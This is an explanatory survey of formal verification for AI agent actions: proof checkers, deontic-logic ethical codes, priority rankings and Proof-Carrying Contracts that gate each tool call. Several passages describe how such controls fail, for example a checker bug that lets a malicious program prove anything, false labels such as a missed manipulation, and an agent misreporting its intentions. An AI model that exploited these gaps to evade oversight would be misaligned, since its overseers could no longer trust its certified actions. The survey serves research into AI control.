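# Formal verification of AI actions against ethical specifications

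## What a machine-checked proof of compliance is

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system does what a precise written description requires. Engineers have applied it to operating systems and aircraft control software. Some researchers now want to apply it to the individual actions of AI agents, which are programs built around an AI model that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a database or a payment service. Under these proposals, an agent supplies a certificate with its action as evidence that the action meets specified conditions, and a separate program can check the certificate. When those conditions express ethical requirements, such as respect for a person's consent, the certificate is evidence that the action complies with those requirements as written.

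A bank might, for example, set four conditions for an AI agent that decides loan applications. The applicant's file must have come from a credit bureau the bank has named. The approval rates of two groups of applicants may differ by at most 5 percentage points. The applicant must have agreed to this use of the data. The agent must also stay within a spending limit while deciding. A loan officer would understand these conditions immediately, but a program can't check them until someone defines their terms precisely.

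### Verification and validation

A specification is a statement, in a formal language, of the conditions an action or system must meet. A formal language has a fixed grammar and a fixed meaning for every symbol, so its statements aren't open to interpretation as ordinary sentences are. Verification establishes that something meets its specification, while validation establishes that the specification describes what people want. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, repeats an informal version from the software engineer Barry Boehm, in which the question for verification is "Am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "Am I building the right product?"

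For the bank, verification means comparing the gap between the two groups' approval rates with the 5-point figure, and a proof can settle only that comparison. Validation means judging whether 5 points is the right figure, whether these are the right two groups, and whether fair lending means equal approval rates at all.

### Testing, monitoring and proof

If the bank tests its agent on past applications, it can count breaches only in the cases it runs. An agent that handles ten thousand files properly may still mishandle the next one. Tests are still useful for finding faults. Luckcuck cites a study in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field trial.

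A monitor checks an agent's behaviour during a run, and its results apply only to that run. It compares the trace, the ordered record of the agent's steps (including data read, tools called and approvals obtained), with the specification. If a step doesn't comply, the monitor can log the failure, alert a person or block the step.

A proof about a system covers every case that a mathematical description of the situation allows, including cases nobody has yet met, and it is available before the system runs. But its guarantee depends on how well the description matches the world. Luckcuck calls the difference between a design-time model and the world the "reality gap", and describes a driverless-vehicle project that guarded against it. Its engineers verified at design time that the modelled vehicle always keeps a safe distance from others, and on the road a monitor brings the vehicle to a safe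 stop if the surroundings no longer match the model.

### Finding a proof and checking it

The most direct way to verify a system is model checking, in which a program visits every state that a model of the system can reach and checks whether the required property holds. One team that Luckcuck describes used it to show that the software flying a pilotless aircraft obeys the UK's Rules of the Air, which also bind human pilots. Model checking runs without human guidance, but there can be too many states for any computer to check. For example, ten yes-or-no facts about a loan applicant give 1,024 combinations, and forty give more than a trillion.

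Theorem proving avoids enumerating states by deriving the property from general rules, much as a mathematician would, so it can deal with infinitely many states. Automated solvers now do a good part of this work. A solver takes a logical formula and searches for values that make it true. To prove that a condition always holds, one gives the solver the opposite of the condition. If no values satisfy the opposite, the condition always holds. *bpf* (Sun, 2025), a proposed change to the Linux operating system, gives a small example. A program computes a number that is either 0 or −134, whatever the input. Some of its code runs only if that number is negative and also equals −136. The solver returns a 715-step proof that no input meets both requirements, so that code can never run.

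A proof checker is a small program that takes a goal and a formal proof, written as a list of steps. It accepts the proof only if each step applies a known rule of the logic in exactly the permitted form and the last line matches the goal. For example, one rule allows a step from "the file came from the bureau and the applicant agreed" to "the applicant agreed". No rule allows a step from the same statement to "the applicant is creditworthy", so the checker rejects any proof containing that step.

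Checking a proof is easier than finding one because the checker never has to search. Finding a proof means choosing at every step among many rules and intermediate claims, most of which lead nowhere, while the checker reads through a finished list once. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) compares this to a puzzle, whose solution is easier to check than to find. By Sun's figures, solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code and the checker has about 5,000. The checker gets through the largest proofs, which are about 8 megabytes long, in about three seconds. Nobody needs to trust the solver, because a faulty one can at worst produce a proof that the checker rejects.

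All this relies on the checker being sound. A sound checker never certifies anything false, though it may leave some true things uncertified. Sun and Su, in *Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof*, distinguish soundness from completeness, which means that a verifier proves a condition whenever it holds. For programs in general, no automatic verifier can guarantee both and always finish, so designers give up completeness. Linux, for example, verifies small programs before loading them into its kernel, and it rejects many harmless ones. Sun used solver-generated proofs to get 403 of 512 previously rejected programs accepted. At the bank, the same kind of failure would make an applicant wait for a proper loan because the agent had not found a proof.

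A proof checker's soundness also depends on its code, which can have bugs. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used language for writing and checking proofs, fixed one in July 2026. The bug let a malicious program make the checker accept any statement as a theorem, including a contradiction, even under Lean's strictest checking procedure. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have the bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that an attacker could combine it with a different flaw in nanoda. Lean hosts several independent checkers because a disagreement between two of them reveals a bug in at least one that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

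### Proof-carrying code

The practice of attaching a proof to something untrusted comes from operating systems. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applies it to packet filters, small programs that applications use to select the network traffic they want. A filter runs fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a faulty or hostile filter there could overwrite the system's own data. The standard safeguard was to interpret the filter and check its memory accesses as it ran. Necula and Lee's alternative, proof-carrying code, does all the checking before the first run, and their filters ran about ten times faster than interpreted ones.

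The host first publishes a safety policy. The policy for packet filters had four rules: a filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area of memory; it may write only to the scratch area; it may jump only forwards in its own code, which ensures that it finishes; and it must leave certain processor registers alone. The supplier, whom the host does not trust, writes a filter, proves that it obeys the rules, and sends the code and proof together. The host works out from the code itself which statement needs a proof, then checks that the supplier's proof proves exactly that statement. If it does, the filter runs at full speed with no further checks.

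The statement has a simple overall form. For every possible starting state of the registers and memory,

Pre ⟹ VC

Here Pre, the precondition, lists what the host guarantees whenever it calls the code, for example that a packet is at least 64 bytes long. VC, the verification condition, lists what must be true for the code to run safely. The host computes VC by working backwards through the instructions and adding a requirement for each memory access.

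Necula and Lee show the procedure on a program that has access to one entry in a kernel table. The entry holds a tag and a data word, and the program may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The program reads both, jumps to the end if the tag is zero, and otherwise adds one to the data. Each read contributes the demand that the address be readable. The write contributes the demand that the data word be writable, but only where the tag is not zero, because in the other case the program never reaches the write. Leaving aside the arithmetic on addresses, the result is

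VC = readable(tag) ∧ readable(data) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⟹ writable(data))

where ∧ means "and". The host's precondition promises the same things, so the proof is short. Had the programmer left out the test of the tag, VC would have demanded a writable data word in every case, and no proof would exist.

Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they call a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof for a packet filter. The host checked a proof in 1 to 3 milliseconds, using about five pages of C code. An attacker can't get unsafe code accepted by tampering with the code or its proof. Altered code normally requires a proof of a different statement, so the old proof fails. If the code and proof still match, the altered code is also safe. A digital signature is weaker evidence because it shows who supplied the code, not whether the code is safe.

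### From memory safety to ethical conditions

The rules "write only if the tag is not zero" and "use the data only if the applicant agreed" have the same logical form, so a proof checker would treat them the same way. They differ in how their symbols relate to the things they stand for.

In the packet filter, every symbol refers to something inside the machine, and the host makes the precondition true by setting aside the scratch memory and passing its address to the filter. A bank cannot make it true that an applicant agreed. It has a record of a ticked box, and somebody has to decide whether the tick amounts to agreement, and to what. The origin of the file is a similar problem, because it depends on events at another company. The condition on approval rates differs from the packet filter's precondition because it applies to a series of decisions, so whether one more refusal breaks it depends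 on the others. The spending limit is the closest to the packet filter, and Necula and Lee mention control over resource usage as a policy that their method could express.

Even a memory-safety policy takes work to write. In *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, Fink (2026) reports on a prototype for eBPF, the Linux successor to packet filters, and calls defining the safety policy "a central design problem" because the policy must cover a long list of kernel functions and keep up as they change. People also disagree about what an ethical policy should contain. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) states that a certificate does not prove that the formal condition reflects ethical or legal requirements, and that mathematics, logic and cryptography alone cannot close this gap.

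### Certificates for systems, actions and data

A certificate can cover everything a system might do. For the bank, it would show that the agent stays within the spending limit on every possible application. Necula and Lee's proofs are of this kind, since each covers a filter's behaviour on all packets. So is the proof by the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, that its code matches its specification. Such proofs require access to the software's inner workings and suit software made of explicit rules. Luckcuck notes that neural networks are much harder to inspect, so proving something about every future decision of an agent built on one is far more ambitious.

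Certifying a single action requires less. In Gabbay's scheme, the agent submits a proposed action with a proof that it satisfies an agreed policy, and the receiving system checks the proof without inspecting the agent or repeating its computation. Ciliberto and colleagues also require a proof with each tool call. A certificate for one loan is valid even if the agent is careless or hostile, but it is not evidence that the next loan will comply.

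Other certificates concern the data behind the decision, such as who issued the applicant's file and whether it has been altered since. Reasoning about a file's contents cannot establish where it came from, so part of the evidence has to come from cryptography. A signature from the bureau ties the file to whoever holds the bureau's key. A commitment is a cryptographic value that fixes some data without revealing them, so a bank that publishes one for today's records cannot replace them later without detection. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. The bank could use one to convince an auditor that an applicant's income exceeds a threshold without disclosing the income. An attestation is a signed statement, often by hardware, of which software is running or what a device measured. It would let the auditor confirm that the program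 deciding the loan is the one the bank approved.

The four loan conditions require different certificates. The one for the file's origin covers data. Those for consent and spending cover an individual decision, though consent also requires a trustworthy record. The one for approval rates covers the system or a batch of its decisions.

### The form of every guarantee

Every machine-checked guarantee shows that a condition holds given a specification and a world model, which is a formal description of the situation and of what actions do. In proof-carrying code, the world model consists of the precondition and an idealised processor. Necula and Lee deliberately left caches, timing and interrupts out of that processor because a complete description would have been extremely complex and hard to trust. The assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* include that the hardware behaves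 as the formal model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it.

The Lean reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Even after the strictest check in the manual, a user still has to trust the logic, the checker and its supporting software, and that people made no mistakes in stating the theorem.

At the bank, the world model might include the assumption that the register of consents is up to date. Suppose the applicant withdraws consent in the morning, but the register doesn't update until that night. A proof that afternoon that the applicant agreed is valid, and the checker is right to accept it, but the bank uses the data without consent.

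## Ethical codes written in logic

Researchers have written two kinds of ethical requirement in logic. The first defines which actions are permissible, so an agent needs a proof that its action is one of them. The second ranks actions, so an agent needs a proof that no available alternative ranks higher, which is often untrue of a permissible action.

For an ordinary application, the bank's code may permit its agent to approve the loan, refuse it or pass it to a loan officer, so permission alone doesn't settle what the agent should do. In other cases, no action may be permissible. Suppose the applicant has withdrawn consent to the use of their data, but the bank has promised a decision by the end of the day. The agent must either use the data without consent or break the promise. An agent limited to permissible actions has none to choose from, while one that takes the best available action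 breaks whichever rule matters less.

### Proving that an action is permissible

Deontic logic has operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that robots should "only perform actions that can be proved ethically permissible" in a deontic logic chosen by people. The proof can use the ethical code, general truths (about the order of moments in time, for example) and facts about the robot's surroundings, such as a hospital's floor plan. If the automated prover can't determine whether an action is permissible, the robot suspends the action and people decide. Bringsjord and colleagues don't favor any ethical theory. A hospital could apply a utilitarian rule, which considers only total benefit, to painkiller doses and a fixed duty to mercy killing.

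Standard deontic logic, the simplest system, has one basic operator. Op means that it ought to be the case that p. Writing ¬ for "not", Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, define prohibition (F) and permission (P) from it:

Fp = O¬p

Pp = ¬O¬p

In words, p is forbidden if it ought not to be the case, and permitted if there is no such obligation against it. Two axioms do most of the work:

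K: O(p ⟹ q) ⟹ (Op ⟹ Oq)

D: Op ⟹ ¬O¬p

Under axiom K, if it is obligatory that p implies q, and p is obligatory, then q is also obligatory. Under axiom D, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Suppose the bank's code contains two rules. A complete application obliges the agent to decide, and it ought to be that if the agent decides, it reads the credit file. A proof that the agent may read the file then takes six lines:

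1. complete ⟹ O(decide), from the code
2. O(decide ⟹ read), from the code
3. complete, a fact about this application
4. O(decide), from lines 1 and 3
5. O(read), from lines 2 and 4 by K
6. ¬O¬(read), from line 5 by D

Line 6 is the definition of P(read), so a proof checker accepts the proof. The proof also stays valid whatever is later added to the code, because in this logic extra premises never cancel a conclusion. This causes a problem if the bank later adds a rule that forbids reading the file without consent. If this applicant has not consented, the code yields both O(read) and O¬(read), which contradicts D. The bank then has to make consent a condition of the first rule.

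Requiring a proof of permission also stops the robot from acting when no rule in the code covers an action, because no proof then exists. Under a laxer standard that allowed any action nobody could prove to be forbidden, an oversight in the code would count as permission. Bringsjord and colleagues' standard is sound in the sense used for proof checkers, because it never certifies an action that the code leaves open, but it also blocks some harmless actions.

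Their worked example is an intensive care unit with two robots. The first looks after a patient on life support and could switch off the life support to supply the patient's organs to five other people. The second looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive drug to save money. Standard deontic logic doesn't represent agents, so "it ought to be that the patient gets the drug" doesn't specify who must give it. The example therefore uses a logic based on the work of the philosopher John Horty, which has an operator for saying that a particular agent ought to see to it that a proposition p is true.

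The hospital has four candidate codes. A harsh utilitarian code obliges the first robot to end life support, and an extended version also obliges the second robot to delay the drug. A humane code obliges the second robot not to delay the drug, and its extended version also obliges the first robot to maintain life support. Of the four codes, only the extended humane code lets the prover derive the best outcome, in which the first patient stays on life support and the second gets the drug. Arkoudas and Bringsjord had implemented the example the year before.

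The derivation also assumes that the robots do what they are strictly obliged to do. It therefore proves that a robot that obeys the code will bring about the best outcome. Showing that a given robot does obey the code requires separate evidence.

### Chisholm's paradox

Bringsjord and colleagues concede that their method does not cover situations in which somebody has already done wrong. Such situations will arise even if robots never fail in their duties, because the people who work with them will. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that these situations are hard for deontic logic. In Bringsjord and colleagues' version of his example, s stands for "Jones performs lifesaving surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he is going to".

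1. Jones ought to perform the surgery: O(s)
2. It ought to be that if Jones performs the surgery, he tells the patient: O(s ⟹ t)
3. If Jones doesn't perform the surgery, he ought not to tell the patient that he will: ¬s ⟹ O¬(t)
4. Jones doesn't perform the surgery: ¬s

All four sentences have probably been true together in some hospital, yet they lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic. By K, the second sentence gives O(s) ⟹ O(t). Combined with the first sentence, this gives O(t), meaning that Jones ought to tell the patient. The third and fourth sentences together give O¬(t), meaning that Jones ought not to. By D, O(t) and O¬(t) can't both hold.

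Rewriting one of the sentences removes the contradiction but loses the meaning. Suppose the second becomes s ⟹ O(t), to match the third. In this logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Jones doesn't operate, so the new sentence is automatically true, but so is "if Jones operates, he ought to rob the patient". Suppose instead that the third becomes O(¬s ⟹ ¬t), to match the second. This follows from the first sentence alone, but so does its opposite, O(¬s ⟹ t). The new sentence therefore gives Jones no guidance about what to do once he has failed to operate.

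The contradiction matters for certificates because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Once anyone breaks a duty that has a fallback, an agent could produce a valid proof that any action is permissible, and the proof checker would correctly accept it because every step follows the rules.

### Obligations that depend on circumstances

The usual response is to replace the single obligation operator with a conditional one. O(q/p) means that q ought to be the case given p. Its meaning comes from ranking possible situations, called worlds, from better to worse. O(q/p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds among those where p holds.

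For Jones there are four possible worlds, which one might rank like this:

| Rank | Jones operates | Jones tells the patient he will |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no |
| 4 (worst) | no | yes |

In the best world of all, Jones operates, so he ought to operate. Of the two worlds where he operates, the better is the one where he tells the patient, so given that he operates, he ought to tell. Of the two where he doesn't operate, the better is the one where he doesn't tell the patient, so given that he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell. All three duties are consistent with the fact that he doesn't operate, because "he ought to tell" and "he ought not to tell" are relative to different conditions.

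The unconditional duty to tell the patient still holds, because Jones tells the patient in the best world overall. An agent that followed its unconditional duties would mislead the patient. It has to follow its duties given the facts, and whoever uses the logic has to decide which facts belong in the condition. For example, what Jones should say may change again if another surgeon is about to operate.

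### Comparing logics with LogiKEy

Benzmüller and colleagues built a framework called LogiKEy for trying out rival logics on the same rules. One of their tests is close to the bank's situation when it uses data after consent has lapsed. It combines two rules from the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, with a rule from an agreement between a company and a customer:

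- The company must process personal data lawfully, for example with the person's consent.
- If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
- If it has processed data lawfully, it must keep them, as the agreement requires.

The test then adds the fact that the company has processed the data of a man called Peter unlawfully. With the rules in standard deontic logic, the prover found a contradiction within milliseconds. It also proved that the company ought to erase Peter's data, that it ought to keep them, and that there is an obligation to kill Mary, the other person named in the file, who does not appear in the rules. Benzmüller and colleagues then rewrote the rules as conditional obligations in system E, a logic by the philosopher Lennart Åqvist that ranks possible worlds. With this version, a program found a situation that satisfies all the rules at once, and another in which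 the rules hold and nobody has a duty to kill Mary.

LogiKEy keeps the logic, the legal or ethical rules and the application in separate layers, so a designer can change one and see how this affects the others. The framework translates every logic into higher-order logic, a very expressive language that already has good provers. The translation of system E takes about 30 lines. Theorem provers search for proofs that a conclusion follows from the rules, and model finders search for situations where the rules hold and the conclusion fails. Because an error in the translation would spoil every later result, Benzmüller and colleagues cite a proof that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

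The framework can handle more than simple rules. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used it to formalise the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being, and the provers helped them find and repair some minor flaws. But one logic of action and time needs infinitely many worlds, and the model finders can explore only finitely many. Benzmüller and colleagues expect the search for a most suitable deontic logic to remain open for a long time. Experiments of this kind can rule out a logic that gives absurd answers, but they can't show that the surviving logic will give sensible answers to untried rules, so the bank would have to defend its choice of "a human-selected deontic logic".

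### Formalising the doctrine of double effect

Some permissibility tests look at how an action produces its effects. The doctrine of double effect, which has its roots in Catholic theology, allows some actions that do both good and harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote it as conditions that a theorem prover can check:

- The code doesn't forbid the action.
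- Its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set amount, up to a chosen time.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

They left out a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, because it requires reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, which is much harder to automate.

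The condition on means requires a definition of when one effect is a means to another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord delete from the description of the situation every formula that mentions the things involved in the first effect. If the second effect no longer occurs, the first was a means to it. A stone hitting a window is a means to the window's breaking, because without the stone the window stays whole. They call the definition "far from perfect", and it becomes less intuitive when the same object is involved in both effects.

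They tested the conditions on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In the first version, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing the third person in front of it. Each death counts as −1 in both versions, and the prover confirmed that both actions satisfy the conditions on prohibition and intention. The two actions differ only on the condition on means. If the third person is deleted from the description, switching still saves the two people, but they die in the second version because there is nobody to push. The prover therefore accepted the switch and rejected the push, which matches most people's judgments in psychological studies.

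A bank could use the same distinction. An agent uses a harm as a means if it refuses a creditworthy applicant to bring two groups' approval rates within 5 percentage points of each other, but not if it refuses someone who can't repay.

Because the conditions mention intention, the prover needs a statement of what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of two driverless cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Its action fails the test although it looks exactly like the other car's. They conclude that nobody can verify compliance for a system when only its inputs and outputs are visible, and that asking the system for its intentions means trusting it to report them honestly. An inspector can read the explicit goal of a traditional planning program, but an agent built on a neural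 network has no goal in that form, so this condition can't be checked for the bank's agent unless some other method can establish what the agent intends.

### Proving that no better option was available

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues at the University of Liverpool took up the other kind of requirement, that the agent choose the best available action, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. They designed a program to control an unmanned aircraft. The program treats ethical principles as constraints that it may violate if every option violates at least one. In normal flight it follows plans that its designers have already verified against the Rules of the Air. If those plans run out or stop working, the program asks a separate route planner for new ones. The planner labels each new plan with the principles it might violate, and the program chooses a plan using an ethical policy, which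 ranks principles by how bad it is to violate them.

In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a staff member has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner offers three routes. In the table, a higher rank means a more serious violation.

| Route | What it puts at risk (rank) | Gravest rank |
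|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), a person (3) | 3 |
| Straight on | A manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left. Going straight would violate only one principle, but the policy ranks actions by the gravity of their violations before their number.

The team then used a model checker to verify that if the agent selected a plan that violated some principle, this was "only because all the other available options were worse" (*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, 2018). The abstract of *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) says that the agent chooses the most ethical plan only "to the best of its beliefs". Its beliefs are the facts stored in its memory, including the planner's labels. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis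 and colleagues, 2017) confirms that the agent relies on outside sources to identify which principles an action would violate. If the planner had failed to notice the person on the right, it would have labelled the right turn only for damage to the aircraft. The agent would have chosen that turn, and the verified property would still have been true.

The model checker can also test the policy itself. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes an emergency landing in which the possible sites are an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The policy ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The model checker went through every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field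 is available. Proving that the program follows the ranking is verification. Dennis and Fisher compare checks like the one on the road to validation, because they test whether the ranking leads to the conduct people wanted.

### The consequence engine

Simulation is one possible source of the planner's labels. The roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues built a "consequence engine" that simulates each action open to a robot, scores the predicted outcomes and passes on only the least harmful actions. They tested it with small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for people heading towards a hole. The rescuing robot could divert a "person" by moving into its path. It succeeded every time when one person was at risk, but with two at risk it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

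In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine in a language that a model checker could analyse. Since a model checker of this kind needs a finite number of states, they replaced the laboratory floor with a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. They proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They couldn't prove that people never fall into the hole, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the person. They did prove, for each of the two people, that the person doesn't fall in if the robot registers that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them.

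Even this narrower result depends on the details of the model, and it holds largely because the robot so often has no safe path. If both people moved towards the hole at once and the robot could reach either, it would have to leave one at risk. That never happened on the grid, because the robot's first move always took it to a corner from which the hole blocked its way to the second person. Dennis and colleagues calculated that the second person falls in about 72% of the time.

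In a second verification, Dennis and colleagues removed the grid and gave the engine four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. The model checker covered all 65,536 resulting cases. The engine selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole only when it predicted the same for every other action. It selected an action that put the robot in the hole only when every alternative led to that outcome or to harm to a human.

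This proof covers how the engine chooses an action based on its predictions, but not whether those predictions are right. Dennis and colleagues list other limits. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it may enter a situation where every later option is bad. It treats an outcome as equally bad in all contexts. It also treats any harm to a human as worse than any harm to the robot, so it would let the robot be destroyed to avoid standing slightly too close to somebody.

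### Comparing violations by priority

The more recent *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes a similar ranking for AI systems built on language models. Formal ethical properties would guide a model's training as well as its choice of actions. So far, Drechsler and Plump have demonstrated the part that chooses actions, as a short program in C.

Each property in their scheme has a priority number and may also carry a mark that makes it a hard rule. For each candidate action, the program receives a yes or no for each property, according to whether the action violates it. To compare two actions, it goes through these steps:

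1. If one action violates a hard rule and the other doesn't, the program prefers the one that doesn't.
2. Otherwise, it counts each action's violations at the highest priority level. If the counts differ, it prefers the action with fewer.
3. If the counts are equal, it moves to the next level down and repeats the comparison.
4. If the counts are equal at every level, it reports that the code doesn't decide the matter.

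In the main example, an attacker asks where someone is. The code gives protection of life a priority of 100 and truthfulness a priority of 50. A true answer endangers the person, so its only violation is at level 100, while a false answer's only violation is at level 50. The counts already differ at level 100, so the program ranks the false answer higher without needing an explicit rule that lying is acceptable when it saves a life. It still records that the false answer violates truthfulness.

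If the two numbers are swapped, so that truthfulness has 100 and life has 50, the answers differ at the top level, truthfulness, where the false answer has one violation and the true answer has none. The program therefore tells the attacker where the person is. The facts and the program are unchanged, and this verdict follows from the new ethical code as strictly as the first did from the original.

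The numbers express only an order, so 100 against 50 gives the same result as 51 against 50. A single violation at a higher level therefore outweighs any number of violations below it. Each property gets only a yes or no, so an action that endangers one person and an action that endangers a thousand both count as one violation of the rule about life. If the two actions are equal in other respects, the program reports a tie. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a total order may be too rigid and suggest that later versions could consider context, thresholds and degrees of risk.

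They treat ties as useful. In their view, a program that broke ties arbitrarily would give a false impression of ethical certainty, so they would rather ask a person or add a property. In their illustration, non-discrimination is a hard rule, so no gain in convenience can justify a discriminatory action while a non-discriminatory one is available. The bank might give privacy a priority of 40 and its promises 30. The agent would then miss the deadline if it was close and the applicant had withdrawn consent.

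The same comparison works on whole traces. A property may require consent before the agent reads a file, or require the agent to delete the data when the task is over, and the program can count violations of these properties like any others. Priya and Rao, whom Drechsler and Plump cite, combined deontic and temporal operators to check fairness in COMPAS, a system that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

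### Whether a valid proof shows that an action is ethical

A valid proof of this kind establishes that a verdict follows from a declared code and the facts as somebody labelled them. The verdict may still be wrong, because the code is bad or a label is false. In the hospital example, a prover using the harsh utilitarian code derives that the first robot ought to end its patient's life, and a proof checker accepts the derivation.

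Drechsler and Plump illustrate a false label with an assistant that uses misleading emotional pressure to steer a user towards a decision. Their program receives only a yes or no for "manipulates the user" from whatever component interprets the conversation. If that component misses the pressure, the program finds nothing wrong. At the bank, "the applicant agreed" is the same kind of label. The difficult moral judgment is often made during labelling, before the proof starts.

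A code can also produce bad results when the people programming it know it well. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that they and others programmed with the doctrine of double effect. During a fire at night, the house can turn on the lights and tell people to leave, but they can leave only if they can see. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and gave the lights being on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The total value of doing both is clearly positive. But the lights being on counts as a bad effect, however small, and it is a means of getting people out. The doctrine forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one, so the house did not evacuate them.

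The program had applied the doctrine correctly, but the people who built it could not at first agree on what to change. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. This assigns the −1 to an effect that plays no part in getting people out, so evacuation becomes permissible. The verdict therefore depends on which effect is given the negative value, even though the facts about the house, the fire and the people stay the same.

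Defenders of formal codes reply that they never promised to settle ethics. Drechsler and Plump state that their method doesn't prove any ethical theory correct, but is valuable because it makes disagreement explicit. Two institutions that rank privacy and transparency differently can run the same program, see where their decisions differ, and trace the difference to a line in each ethical code. When a company instead instils values through training examples, the ranking is implicit in those examples, and outsiders can't dispute a specific line.

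That is a real advantage for the ranking of life and truthfulness, which anybody can read and reverse. It applies less well to labels from a neural network, because a critic can see that the network's label was "no manipulation" but not why. The smart home also shows that people can read a code without foreseeing what it implies. Dennis and Fisher use it as a counterexample to some researchers' argument that a code needs no further verification if the people affected approve its values and priorities, since many people would have approved the smart home's rules without noticing the problem.

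They recommend testing the code as well as reading it. For the smart home, they tried to verify that the system always chooses to evacuate in a fire, day or night, whatever else is happening. The bank could similarly list cases on which its staff already agree, such as an applicant who has withdrawn consent or a file from a bureau the bank hasn't named, and check that the code gives the expected answer in each. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values over time could rerun such checks after each change and alert people if the new values conflict with standard ethics.

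## Requiring a proof before each action

Nobody can check Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's condition on intention for an agent built on a neural network, because such an agent has no explicit goal to inspect. A condition on the action alone avoids this problem because it can be proved without referring to the agent. Several proposals from 2026 therefore leave the agent unverified and place a checking program between it and its tools. The program lets an action run only if a proof, or other evidence it can check, shows that the action meets the stated conditions.

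Testing an agent can't give the same assurance as a proof about a particular application. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* contrasts a language model's accuracy, which is an average over many inputs, with the guarantee from a sound verifier, which holds for each input. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer, whichever model produced it.

### How Proof-Carrying Contracts work

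Ciliberto and colleagues designed Proof-Carrying Contracts for two situations. In one, a person delegates work to their own assistant, which may make mistakes or obey instructions hidden in a web page. In the other, a client hires an agent from another company and can't inspect it. In both, the parties write their agreement as a formal contract with these parts:

- clauses, which must hold at every moment while the contract is running
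- a goal, whose proof settles the contract, for example by releasing a payment
- tools, which are the only operations open to the agent, each with a model of its possible effects
- a view, which is the part of the situation that the agent can see
- terms for ending the contract in other ways, such as a refund at a deadline.

The agent works inside the Airlock, a sealed environment that holds whatever the contract protects, such as money or a password. The Airlock's software is open, and both parties can use attestation to confirm that the agreed version is running.

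The contract uses a state, which is a record of relevant facts about the situation, such as the amount spent so far. A tool model is a relation D(i, s, s′), where i is the input the agent chooses, s is the state before the call, and s′ is any state that could occur during or after it. The model has to include failures, late replies and changes other people make in the meantime. It may also include outcomes that never happen, though this can rule out some harmless calls.

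Let C(s) mean that all the clauses hold in state s. When an agent that sees the view v requests a call with input i, the Airlock works out the statement that needs a proof, called the obligation. For every state s in which the contract is running, the clauses hold and the agent would see v,

∃s′ D(i, s, s′) ∧ ∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) ⟹ C(s′))

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The second half requires every outcome in the model to satisfy the clauses. The first half requires the model to contain at least one outcome. Without it, a call that the model didn't cover at all would pass, because a statement about every member of an empty set is automatically true. Since the obligation covers every state that fits the agent's view, the agent can't rely on a favourable guess about anything hidden from it.

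Each call then goes through these steps:

1. The Airlock reads the current state and shows the agent its view.
2. The agent chooses a call and submits it with a proof.
3. The Airlock forms the obligation and passes it to the proof checker with the agent's proof.
4. If the checker accepts the proof, the Airlock runs the call and returns the result. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.
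5. The Airlock runs a control step of its own, which can wait, correct a problem or close the contract. In one example, it stops cloud computing jobs before they exceed a budget.

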